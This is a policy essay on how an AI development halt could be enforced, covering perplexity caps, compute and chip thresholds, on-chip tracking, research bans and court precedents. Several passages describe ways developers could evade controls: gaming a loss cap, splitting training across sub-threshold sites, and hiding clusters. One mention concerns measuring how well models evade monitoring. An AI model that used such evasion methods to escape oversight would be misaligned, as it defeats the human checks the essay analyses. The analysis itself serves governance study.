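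Pre-training is only part of what makes a model capable. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's pre-training loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A 2023 cap on perplexity at GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of the company's progress up to late 2025, including reasoning models.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The paper calls loss an excellent research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it misses everything that comes from reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. In *Anthropic の研究* (2026), the Japanese news site oaoage reports that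 loss and the index rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders, since GPT-4.5 has a lower loss but scores 12 points worse.

Kaplan also objects that companies under a limit could change the measured number by adjusting the training setup or the test format, and that they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous path. He would rather combine several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights the related worry that companies could spend the time under a cap finding better ways to train.

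In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap, using 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. He fitted a line that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index from its release date and its loss before post-training. Among models with equal loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. A cap would therefore have slowed progress by about half at most, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent for the share of progress that continued. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over exactly to a world with a cap, because companies there would concentrate on post-training. The models he studied could also learn from closed models that kept getting better, and that improvement would stop in a full halt. His estimate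 of the progress that would continue could therefore be too low or too high.

Comparing loss per token across companies is difficult but probably manageable. Models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token without making them any smarter. Ivanov corrected for this in his analysis, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test.

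Larsen and colleagues worry more about cheating. A model trained never to produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on normal text and could still be extremely capable. Auditors would catch that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden capabilities. Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to keep finding better methods that the cap stops them from using. If someone leaked or stole those methods, or the cap ended, progress could jump. They still support the proposal as one part of a larger set of limits, and want that set to include limits on algorithmic progress.

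The more basic problem with using perplexity to enforce a halt is that somebody has to run the test, so it works only on developers who let auditors in. A group training in secret on undeclared chips would be breaking the law whatever its model's loss, and inspectors would still have to find it by looking for hardware. Perplexity can't replace a compute threshold, but it might help governments decide when to lower one, since a falling loss at constant compute is direct evidence that methods have improved.

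### Complicated rules and harmless computing

Even a plain compute threshold depends on definitions that developers can design around. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates count only the final pre-training run, but the European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so the same model can have two different totals. The MIRI draft has to specify how to count arithmetic at different precisions, and how fast a connection between two sets of chips must be before they count as one cluster.

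Limits that use an efficiency multiplier or an estimate of breakout time are easier to dispute than a fixed number. American and Chinese inspectors can disagree about the theory of AI progress behind them, not just about a measurement, and a government caught exceeding such a limit could always find an expert who calculated it differently. This favors plain FLOP and chip limits that fall on a schedule, with the more sophisticated measures used to revise the schedule.

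Simple limits separate dangerous computing from harmless computing less well as they fall. A hardware limit of 16 H100-equivalents affects very few private individuals, but a limit of 0.2 covers people who play video games, edit films or run scientific simulations, and you can't tell from a chip's speed what its owner is using it for. The MIRI draft's exceptions for safe uses don't solve this problem, because someone would have to check that a run described as medical research really was.

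Training limits would reach harmless work nearly as soon. After five years at the middle rate, developers would need approval for runs above 10^20 FLOP, a twentieth of what it took to train GPT-2 in 2019. After seven and a half years, the threshold would be 10^19 FLOP, which a student could pass by running a gaming card for 14 hours.

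## What could be monitored, from data centers down to home computers

A lower limit helps only if inspectors can find the machines it covers, and small machines are harder to find than large ones. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They set the MIRI draft's limit at 16 partly because anything lower would be even harder to enforce.

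The table shows how the search for a cluster changes with the cluster's size. It lists the tools the drafters rate very useful to a government searching its own territory. The last column gives an upper limit on the number of clusters of each size, calculated by dividing the world's stock, around 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, by the size of the cluster.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Most useful tools | Deadline for registering | Most sites that could exist |
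|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Mandatory reporting, sales records, satellites, inspections, interviews | Day 1 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | The same | Day 1 | 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections, interviews | Day 10 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 117 days | Mandatory reporting, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, undercover operations, black-market monitoring | Day 100 | 500,000 |
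| 16 | 2 years | Mandatory reporting, payments to owners, undercover operations, black-market monitoring | Year 2 | 3 million |
| 1 | 32 years | None | Never | 50 million |

The real number of small clusters must be far below these upper limits, because five cloud companies own most of the world's AI computing and keep it at very large sites.

### Large data centers

An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Such a site has its own substation and transmission lines, covers a lot of land and gives off a lot of heat, all of which satellites can see. Burying the power lines wouldn't help much, since satellites would also see the digging. Some factories use as much power as a data center, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check that it isn't a disguised data center, which would be obvious from inside.

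Few people need to cooperate for data centers of this size to be monitored. Most of the owners are well-known companies, the press has reported on many of the sites, and intelligence agencies probably know about the others. The draft would let these data centers stay where they are, under private ownership.

Checking what the chips are doing is harder than finding them. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could require slow network cables that allow only inference. They could also rerun some of the operator's declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If no method gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

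The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, monitors over 700 declared facilities using more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. There can't be more than about 500 data centers with 100,000 H100-equivalents each, so a well-funded agency could plausibly monitor them all.

Power use will become a weaker clue as chips become more efficient. Seven megawatts runs about 10,000 H100s. Leading chips do about 40 percent more computation per watt each year, so after five years at that rate, seven megawatts would run the equivalent of about 54,000 H100s. A halt would probably slow this trend, but the largest cluster that could escape notice would still grow while the limit on permitted clusters fell.

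### Smaller clusters

A cluster of 1,000 H100s fits in an ordinary building, so satellites are only somewhat useful for finding it. Governments would depend more on sales records. NVIDIA, AMD, Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro know who bought their hardware, at least for the first sale. Authorities could compare these records with what owners declare. Even a secret state program probably bought its chips through a traceable seller at some point. Data center staff and cooling technicians could help identify clusters that the records miss.

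The inspectors' workload grows quickly as clusters get smaller. If 2 percent of the world's stock of chips were in clusters of 100, inspectors would have 10,000 sites to cover, about 14 times as many as the IAEA covers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant, and the same staffing here would take 20,000 people. MIRI proposes that governments move clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips into a manageable number of secure buildings and that the owners use them remotely.

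The draft sets inconsistent deadlines for finding and consolidating clusters above the limit. Its legal text gives each country 120 days for all of them, but the detailed schedule allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s. Two years is more believable, but a hidden cluster of nearly 100 H100s could do about six training runs of 10^24 FLOP in that time.

To find clusters this small, governments would mostly need the methods that police use against smugglers. Officers would pose as buyers and sellers of chips and watch the repair trade. Governments could also encourage people to come forward by buying their chips, or by subsidizing electricity for owners who move their chips to a monitored site. They might buy broken chips too, so that nobody repairs them for secret use.

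Experience with export controls suggests that keeping track of chips would be difficult. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but smuggling is reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as gray markets, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, has so few resources that stopping the trade has been almost impossible. A halt would have one important advantage over export controls, because China would be helping to look for the chips instead of buying them.

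That assumes each government is sincere, and the other would want proof. Inspectors can't easily run undercover operations in another country, so foreign verification would rely more on whistleblowers, spot checks of sales records and inspections that one side can demand when it is suspicious. Scher and colleagues expect many whistleblowers, because countries would sign such an agreement only if many people were already frightened of AI.

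Someone could also spread a training run over several sites, each below the limit. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are, and slow connections between sites still make this kind of evasion somewhat harder. But an inspector who finds 16 chips in a building can't tell from the hardware alone whether they belong to a larger cluster.

### A university with twenty chips

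Suppose a university lab is just over the limit, with 20 H100s that cost it about $520,000 in 2025. Authorities should find the lab without much trouble, since they can easily get data on academic purchases and the university has no strong reason to hide the chips. The lab would declare its chips, and the government would move them to a monitored facility. The lab would still own them and could use them remotely for permitted work.

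Scher and colleagues don't consider this too burdensome, because many researchers already rent computing in the cloud. That seems right for most labs. It would be harder on people who study the hardware itself, or whose data has to stay in the building, as some medical records do.

The lab couldn't avoid the rule by selling four chips, because the draft forbids breaking up a cluster to get under the limit. Two departments with ten chips each might also exceed the limit together. The draft treats machines as one cluster if the connections between them carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, and a fast campus network could exceed that. Somebody would therefore have to inventory the whole campus.

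Monitoring gets harder in this example once the limit starts to fall. After a year at the middle rate, the limit would be 6.4 H100-equivalents, less than one standard eight-H100 server. Yudkowsky and Soares propose starting near that level in their book, with a limit of eight H100s, and Scher and colleagues mention eight as a possible later limit. A limit of eight would cover many more labs and small companies, for a fairly modest gain. Eight H100s take four years to reach 10^24 FLOP instead of two, but at the middle rate, progress in methods would offset that delay in nine months.

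### Checks built into the chips

Searching would be easier if chips automatically reported their locations. In ping-based location verification, a server at a known place sends a message to a chip, and the chip replies with a code that no other chip can produce. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's message must be within 1,000 kilometers. Using several servers can narrow the area.

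CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a research center at Georgetown University, recommends this method over the alternatives, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. The method would get cheaper relative to inspections as the number of chips grew. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that location checks have serious shortcomings that policymakers have mostly overlooked. It also recommends making a single organization responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales.

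These checks work better for export controls than for a halt. They can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is now in China, but not whether it is training a model. They are also far too imprecise to show whether 16 chips in a city are in one room or in 16 homes.

The US Congress is close to requiring something like this. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smuggling. As drafted, it would let companies confirm where their chips are through inspections, their own written assurances or pings. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after passage to impose a requirement. Rehman also objects that this version calls for "periodic" inspections but not surprise ones, so a smuggler might have time to move the chips.

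Since July, the bill has been part of a package headed for Congress's annual defense bill. The other two parts are the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). On December 3, 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The final text was not yet public the next day, and its tracking rules may differ from earlier versions. A June amendment from one of the sponsors, Huizenga (2026), started with an official assessment of which mechanisms could work. The Commerce Department has acted separately with a November rule, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes as the department's first policy response to a scandal involving NVIDIA's former chief executive.

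The chip industry has resisted mandatory tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Bill Foster, a congressman and former chip designer who cosponsored the act, NVIDIA representatives told him privately that tracking is feasible. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. The company already sells data center operators a monitoring tool that could indicate which country a chip is in.

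Trade groups also want proof that location checks work at global scale before they become mandatory. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that nobody can prove this without deploying the checks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy raises a separate objection, that a tracking feature could give hackers a new way into the systems that run on these chips. That risk is real but much smaller for a feature that only answers pings than for one that can turn a chip off.

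Remote disabling is more controversial. Foster's original plan, according to Reuters, would have stopped chips from starting up without a valid export license. Foster now intends to introduce a bill next year that would require a license to operate any advanced GPU. The MIRI draft lists remote deactivation as one way for the United States and China to shut down chips whose use they can't verify. NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in an August 2025 blog post that kill switches would help hackers. The danger would be greater under a halt, because an attacker who stole the deactivation codes might be able to turn off a whole country's AI chips at once.

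Other designs don't need a permanent connection to a central authority. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tamper-proof limits on computation, licenses that work offline, and chips that operate only as part of a fixed set. An offline license might allow a certain number of operations, after which the chip would stop until its owner entered a new code. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some of these ideas aren't ready, particularly those that require hardware changes.

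Scher and colleagues rely on an earlier estimate that it would take two to five years to develop on-chip mechanisms secure against a capable state that might cheat but would suffer badly if caught. Less secure versions could be ready in months. Once the mechanisms are developed, producing new chips that include them might take four more years. Scher and colleagues hope that governments could retrofit old chips in one or two years if they already knew where the chips were.

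Including retrofitting, reliable remote control of AI chips would take three to seven years from the start of serious work, and the drafters knew of no significant progress as of 2025. If the danger level starts at 10^24 FLOP and falls at the middle rate, the hardware limit drops below one gaming card in a little under five years. Remote control might therefore become reliable at about the time the problem moves from data centers to homes.

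### A gaming PC bought before the halt

The MIRI draft would not require anyone to register a gaming PC. A card with 0.2 H100-equivalents needs about 19 months to reach 10^22 FLOP and 160 years to reach 10^24. The drafters object to monitoring home computers on both practical and moral grounds. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues, who generally favor regulating AI through its hardware, also recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

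If the limit falls far enough to cover home computers, governments may have to choose between ignoring them and ending the halt. Whether they face that choice depends partly on what they could do about a PC bought for games, with cash, two years before the halt.

Registering sales would be the mildest control. A shop would record the buyer's identity and the graphics card's serial number, and each resale would update the record, as with cars. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international chip registry, but only for high-end data center chips. The MIRI draft asks only for reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent. A registry for gaming cards would affect everyone who bought a new one. It would not cover a card already in an old PC unless the owner voluntarily registered it or sold it to someone who did.

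Location checks would be little better. A manufacturer can add some tracking to an existing chip by updating its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, but the owner could decline the update or keep the machine offline. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling such updates with security patches that people want anyway. This would reach the many owners who install updates routinely, but inspectors would be worried about the owners who don't.

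Remote disabling has the same gap. Future cards could refuse to start without a valid license, but the old PC would keep working. The side effects are also worse, because an outage or a mistake in the licensing system might stop millions of people from using their computers.

Governments could also require manufacturers to make new gaming cards worse at AI, for example by slowing the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses heavily or by preventing cards from working together. NVIDIA tried something similar in 2021, when it limited how fast some gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. By May 2022, a mining company had released software that removed the limit. A limit built into the circuits would be harder to remove than one in software, but it would also slow legitimate work, including game features that use the same arithmetic to sharpen images.

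Limiting memory might be the most practical cap, because users can't add more with software. At 16 bytes per parameter, a card with 8 gigabytes has enough memory to train a model of about half a billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for a card with 32 gigabytes. The smaller card could still run an existing model with perhaps 12 billion parameters at 4 bits each. Film editors and scientists who need a lot of memory would have to apply for an exemption or rent a monitored machine. But the rule would apply only to new cards.

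A buy-back is the only measure aimed directly at the old PC. Offering $2,500 each for ten million powerful graphics cards would cost a government $25 billion. A rich country could afford that, and many gamers would accept the offer, but someone who wanted a card for forbidden training would keep it. To force that person to hand it over, the government would have to search homes or study electricity use, both of which raise legal problems. Electricity use would also be weak evidence, since a gaming PC draws less power than a small electric heater.

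None of these controls reliably reaches a PC that its owner doesn't want to give up. Controls on new cards would gradually work better as old cards broke or became obsolete, but plenty of today's cards will still run in five years. The proposals now in front of legislators don't attempt any of this. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* analyzes a draft of the Chip Security Act that explicitly excludes consumer hardware, avoids mandatory kill switches and postpones any decision on slowing chips down until after a feasibility study. The committee's version covers only chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, while about 72 percent of the AI computing sold since 2022 is inside the country. Even if the law works perfectly, whoever enforces a halt would have to build nearly all of the domestic monitoring from scratch.

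### Fewer chips, or none

Governments would have less to monitor if they reduced the number of chips. The MIRI draft would let the United States and China cap yearly production of AI chips at the number needed to replace old ones and expand modestly. Production would stop at any factory whose output inspectors couldn't track. New chips would be monitored from the factory until they were installed at a declared site.

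Controlling AI chips is among the easier parts of the plan, because they differ from other chips in having large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialized circuits for multiplying matrices. Inspectors could therefore control them without interfering with phones. Gaming cards generally use a different kind of memory. If the limit fell far enough to include them, inspectors would lose their clearest way to tell dangerous products from ordinary ones and would have to regulate part of the general computer market.

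Production limits also affect breakout time, because a country with half as many chips needs twice as long to do a given amount of computation. But that gain is temporary if methods keep improving. At the middle rate of improvement, destroying half the chips would offset nine months of progress, and destroying 90 percent would offset two and a half years.

Stopping chip production alone would reduce the stock very slowly. If a tenth of all chips failed each year, about 17 million H100-equivalents would remain after a decade, far more than anyone needs to train a large model. Production limits are mostly useful for keeping the stock from growing. To delay a cheating country for long, governments would have to dismantle the chip factories as well as destroy the chips. Rebuilding might then take a decade or more, and it would be hard to hide.

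This would be very expensive. The current stock of AI chips would be worth about $1.3 trillion at the H100's 2025 price of $26,000, and perhaps half that at the better prices of newer chips. In the United States, the government would have to compensate the owners. People would also lose the AI services that run on those chips. The factories that make AI chips also make other kinds.

If all AI chips were illegal and had to be destroyed, inspectors would only need to find a chip to establish a violation, whereas any monitoring system requires them to work out what the chip is doing. The MIRI draft's choice to monitor chips instead is reasonable for large data centers but much harder to defend for clusters of a few dozen chips. However, destroying data center chips would do nothing about gaming PCs.

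## Restricting research so that thresholds need not fall

If training methods stopped improving, governments could go much longer without regulating gaming PCs. The amount of computing needed to train a dangerous AI would stay roughly where it was when the halt began, so the limits on chips and training runs could stay there too. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as computing, though they admit that doing so is "normally a bad idea" for research.

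They give three reasons for restricting research anyway. The training compute needed for a given capability falls every year, so ordinary computers would eventually be enough to train dangerous AI. Progress also comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (the MIT study of algorithmic progress puts it far higher), and another such jump could come during a halt with little warning. Finally, somebody might find a different approach to AI that works without large numbers of chips.

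The possibility of a new approach is the most speculative of these reasons, but a cap on computing does the least to address it. Forethought argues that a hard cap alone would slow the steady improvement in algorithms, because most past gains needed scale. But a cap offers no protection against a method that needs little computing. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than today's models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist.

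### What Article VIII covers

Article VIII of the MIRI draft restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing it needs. It also restricts research into ways of evading the compute thresholds and of training across scattered sites, which would let small hidden clusters work together. The restrictions extend to advances in making AI chips and to designs for faster or more efficient ones, partly because efficient chips make a data center easier to hide.

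A division of the agreement's technical body would class all of this work as either controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would prevent banned research and prohibit anyone from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it, or supplying chips for it. The list is long because a company in one country could hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and the drafters want each government to be responsible for stopping the part that happens in its country.

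Under the draft, the division decides which work is controlled and which is banned, and it could change this later. Many researchers would have to ask whether a project was legal before starting it.

The words "significantly" and "dramatically" narrow the restriction considerably. Article VIII in the version on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no such qualifiers. It restricts any change to frontier training methods that improves capabilities or efficiency. It also restricts training methods for consumer hardware and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

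The narrower wording would spare many harmless projects, but it might also allow much of the progress the drafters want to stop. In the NanoGPT speedrun, 77 successive records made training 31 times faster. The average gain per record was under 5 percent, which nobody would call dramatic. To stop such progress, a regulator would have to ban small improvements too, which comes close to banning the field.

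### Approved methods for larger runs

Inspectors could check for banned research without watching researchers, by comparing developers' code with the list of methods approved for training runs above 10^22 FLOP. The list covers model designs, training algorithms, and ways of choosing or generating data, but not prompting or other techniques that leave a model's parameters unchanged. Finding an unlisted method in a developer's code would be evidence that someone had done restricted research.

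The list would also keep new discoveries out of legal products, which would remove much of the profit in making them. It would do little to expose secret research. Barnett's study of 36 pre-training improvements suggests that researchers could have found about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a fifth of the amount at which inspections begin.

Inspectors would find improvements in data harder to detect than improvements in code. A company could apply its approved filtering method to better text without changing the code. Inspectors would have access to all the training data, but to learn whether it was better than last year's, they would probably have to train small models on both.

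### Keeping track of researchers

Scher and colleagues think governments could verify a research ban because few people can do the research. Six recent models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, have about 2,700 listed contributors in total. Allowing for companies that publish no such lists, Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff. The number critical to frontier development is probably in the hundreds. In 2025 the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model.

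The numbers rise quickly beyond that core. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the most relevant hardware companies, and between several million and tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

An agency in each country would keep in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, tell them where the limits were, punish violations, and run a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research, track where they worked, and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. Whistleblowers could get asylum for themselves and their families, and confidentiality agreements could not bind them. Intelligence agencies would look for whatever the other methods missed.

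Interviewing the core group of 5,000 researchers would take few officials. An official who held one interview each working day could do about 200 a year, so 50 officials could see every researcher twice a year. Interviewing at the same rate would take 700 officials for everyone who attends the conferences and 100,000 for ten million people with basic AI skills.

Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, helped keep Soviet nuclear scientists employed on peaceful projects. The same approach might work for AI researchers who lost their jobs to a halt, although it would cost far more per person because AI companies pay so well.

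These methods should work reasonably well against large projects. Any member of a secret 200-person team could become a whistleblower, and the members' absence from other jobs would be conspicuous. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue an alternative approach to AI and be much harder to find. Limits on chips wouldn't stop such a group either.

### When AI does the research

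The head counts rest on the assumption that people do the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing AI systems didn't obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence. That judgment looks less secure now because in 2026 two commercial coding agents beat the best human result on a version of the NanoGPT contest.

Someone who has never been to an AI conference could start a project like that with chips, a capable model and enough knowledge to describe the task, so interviews with known experts would probably miss them. So far this mostly applies to gradual improvements, since METR found no deep ideas in the records that AI agents helped to set. An amateur is still much less likely than an expert to find the next Transformer, but gradual improvements are enough to lower the amount of computing needed to build a dangerous system.

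Governments could require companies that host models to refuse requests for help with AI research. Many companies already watch for users who want help with biological weapons. Requests for training code are harder to detect, because much of it looks like ordinary software work and a user can split a project into small requests. Nobody would be monitoring an open-weight model on a private machine. The drafters warn that monitoring inference could become more expensive, or even impossible, if AI gets more capable before a halt begins.

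### Work with no obvious use in AI

A ban also has to deal with discoveries whose value to AI becomes clear only later. Muon, a training algorithm from the NanoGPT contest, relies on a 1930s method for approximating matrix calculations. Developers have since used Muon on very large models. High-bandwidth memory, now essential to AI chips, first reached customers in a 2015 gaming card from AMD.

No regulator in the 1930s could have recognized that piece of mathematics as AI research. The MIRI draft permits work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, but a proof about matrices has no particular application. The draft's channel for reporting accidental discoveries would help only if the discoverer understood what they had found. The most workable rule would probably leave mathematics alone and restrict the later step of testing an idea on a general-purpose model. This would give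 up some protection, because the idea would be public and a secret group could test it.

Research on AI hardware is harder to separate from other research, because the processes that make smaller transistors for AI chips also make them for phones. The draft would restrict advances in making "AI-relevant chips or chip components." A strict reading of that phrase would stop much of the chip industry's research, while a loose one would let computing keep getting cheaper. An AI chip designer could then use the improved factories as soon as the halt ended or someone broke it.

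### Nuclear secrets

Nuclear physics is the main precedent for treating ideas as dangerous materials, and the secrecy began with the physicists themselves. Before the United States entered the Second World War, Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues to withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb, including a paper showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. Withholding a single result can delay a rival considerably. According to a history of classification quoted in *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), German scientists made their own measurement of graphite, got it wrong, and turned to heavy water, which they could never obtain in sufficient quantity.

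The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made this kind of secrecy compulsory. Information about designing or making nuclear weapons is "born secret," meaning it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person works at a university or at home. The Department of Energy can declassify it later. Mark and Scher consider the act a ready model for classifying AI research.

The government tested the rule in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine argued that the information was already public, but the government argued, in a brief quoted in the New York Law Journal, that even Morland's original work could be "classified at birth." The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin blocked publication in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Judge Robert Warren wrote that wrongly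 ruling against the magazine would seriously damage press freedom but could be corrected later, while wrongly ruling against the government might help cause a nuclear war.

Warren's reasoning about irreversible errors applies very well to a halt, since its supporters fear human extinction. His reasoning about Morland's article is harder to apply to AI. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." He thought a country would still need a large industry and skilled scientists, and that the article would only help it avoid dead ends. Better AI methods, however, reduce the amount of industry needed. Publishing them could therefore do more harm than publishing Morland's article, but they would also be harder to keep secret, because many more people could discover and test them.

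The secret still became public when another newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government then dropped the case, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* recounts. No higher court ruled on whether the government can classify a private person's ideas.

Nuclear secrecy has probably helped limit the spread of weapons, but it has never been the only barrier. Mark and Scher note that the basic physics was public, while bomb materials were broadly unavailable. With AI, people can share research from a home computer and begin development on the same machine. Punishing leaks is also difficult, because a public trial may reveal more secrets, and officials often prefer to discipline leakers quietly.

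### Encryption and free speech

In the 1990s the United States tried to control the spread of encryption software, and the resulting court cases are a closer parallel to AI research than the bomb case is. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a license for the program, the academic paper about it, and his instructions in plain English. Even after a long correspondence, Bernstein could not establish how the rules applied to him.

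Bernstein sued, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). It found that cryptographers use source code to express ideas "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations," and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning that the government was stopping speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. The court objected that officials had unlimited discretion, faced no deadline once a case reached the president, and couldn't be challenged in court by unsuccessful applicants. It also cited evidence that people in the field were censoring themselves to avoid offending the officials who granted licenses. The court later withdrew the opinion, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, so it has no binding force.

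Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a similar dispute over programs he wanted to post online for his course on computers and the law. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code but said he might need a license for an electronic copy. He also feared that the rules would stop him from admitting foreign students, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that national security can outweigh that protection, but only if the harms are "real, not merely conjectural." The government had meanwhile changed its rules, and the court sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were lawful.

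These cases suggest that American courts would treat a ban on publishing AI methods with suspicion. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect training algorithms, because researchers write them partly for other people to read. They don't expect it to protect a model's parameters, which are instructions to a machine. The law would therefore leave governments freer to control finished models than the research behind them.

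To stop a publication, the US government would have to show that publishing it would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. The Supreme Court applied that test in 1971, when it let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Most AI papers would fall well short of that level of harm. A method that saves 5 percent of training compute causes no immediate disaster, even though a hundred such methods might make one possible. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for stopping publication because of speculative risks, even existential ones.

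The government would have better prospects in court if it regulated training runs and model releases instead. Mark and Scher think courts would probably allow a licensing system with clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal. They cite a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations, without requiring it to show that an attack was imminent. The ruling supports licensing models more strongly than it supports a ban on teaching ordinary students. Sunstein (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, likewise argues that the serious constitutional problems arise where limits on AI affect human speakers, writers, listeners or readers.

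Congress would also have to pass a law, since no agency now has the power to classify AI research. Updating the rules could then be slow. White House review of a major regulation can take 90 days, public comment 60 days or more, and final review another 90 days. That adds up to eight months, almost as long as the danger level takes to halve at the middle rate. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, as Mark and Scher recommend, but officials would then face fewer checks when deciding what scientists may publish.

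Scher also co-wrote the MIRI draft, so he is not a neutral judge of its legality. In its introduction to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, an account of this work, MIRI calls the analysis a starting point on a subject outside the team's expertise. The conclusion that research bans face a serious constitutional obstacle is still fairly persuasive, because it goes against the drafters' interests.

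### Moratoriums in biology

Biologists have sometimes accepted limits on their research without a court case. In 1974 leading scientists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The Asilomar conference the next year replaced the pause with voluntary guidelines, which still ruled out especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Scher and colleagues take this as evidence that scientists may agree to prohibitions when they face new risks they aren't sure they can contain.

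Asilomar is an encouraging precedent for starting a research ban, but it provides little guidance on sustaining one for decades. The field was small, most of its money came from public grants, and the scientists expected to resume work once they had suitable precautions. AI companies have investors to repay, and a long halt would require their researchers to give up a career rather than wait a year.

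Gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more transmissible or deadly, is a more recent case. In 2014 the American government paused new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the pause in 2017 and began reviewing projects individually. Withholding money is much easier than policing laboratories, and it avoids most of the free-speech problem because scientists can still publish. But it works poorly against research that private companies fund, which includes most frontier AI work.

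In both biological cases, a reviewer could also describe the experiments in advance by the organism and property involved. AI research has no equally clear boundary, because the same change to a training method might improve a translation program or bring superintelligence closer.

### The objection from scientific freedom

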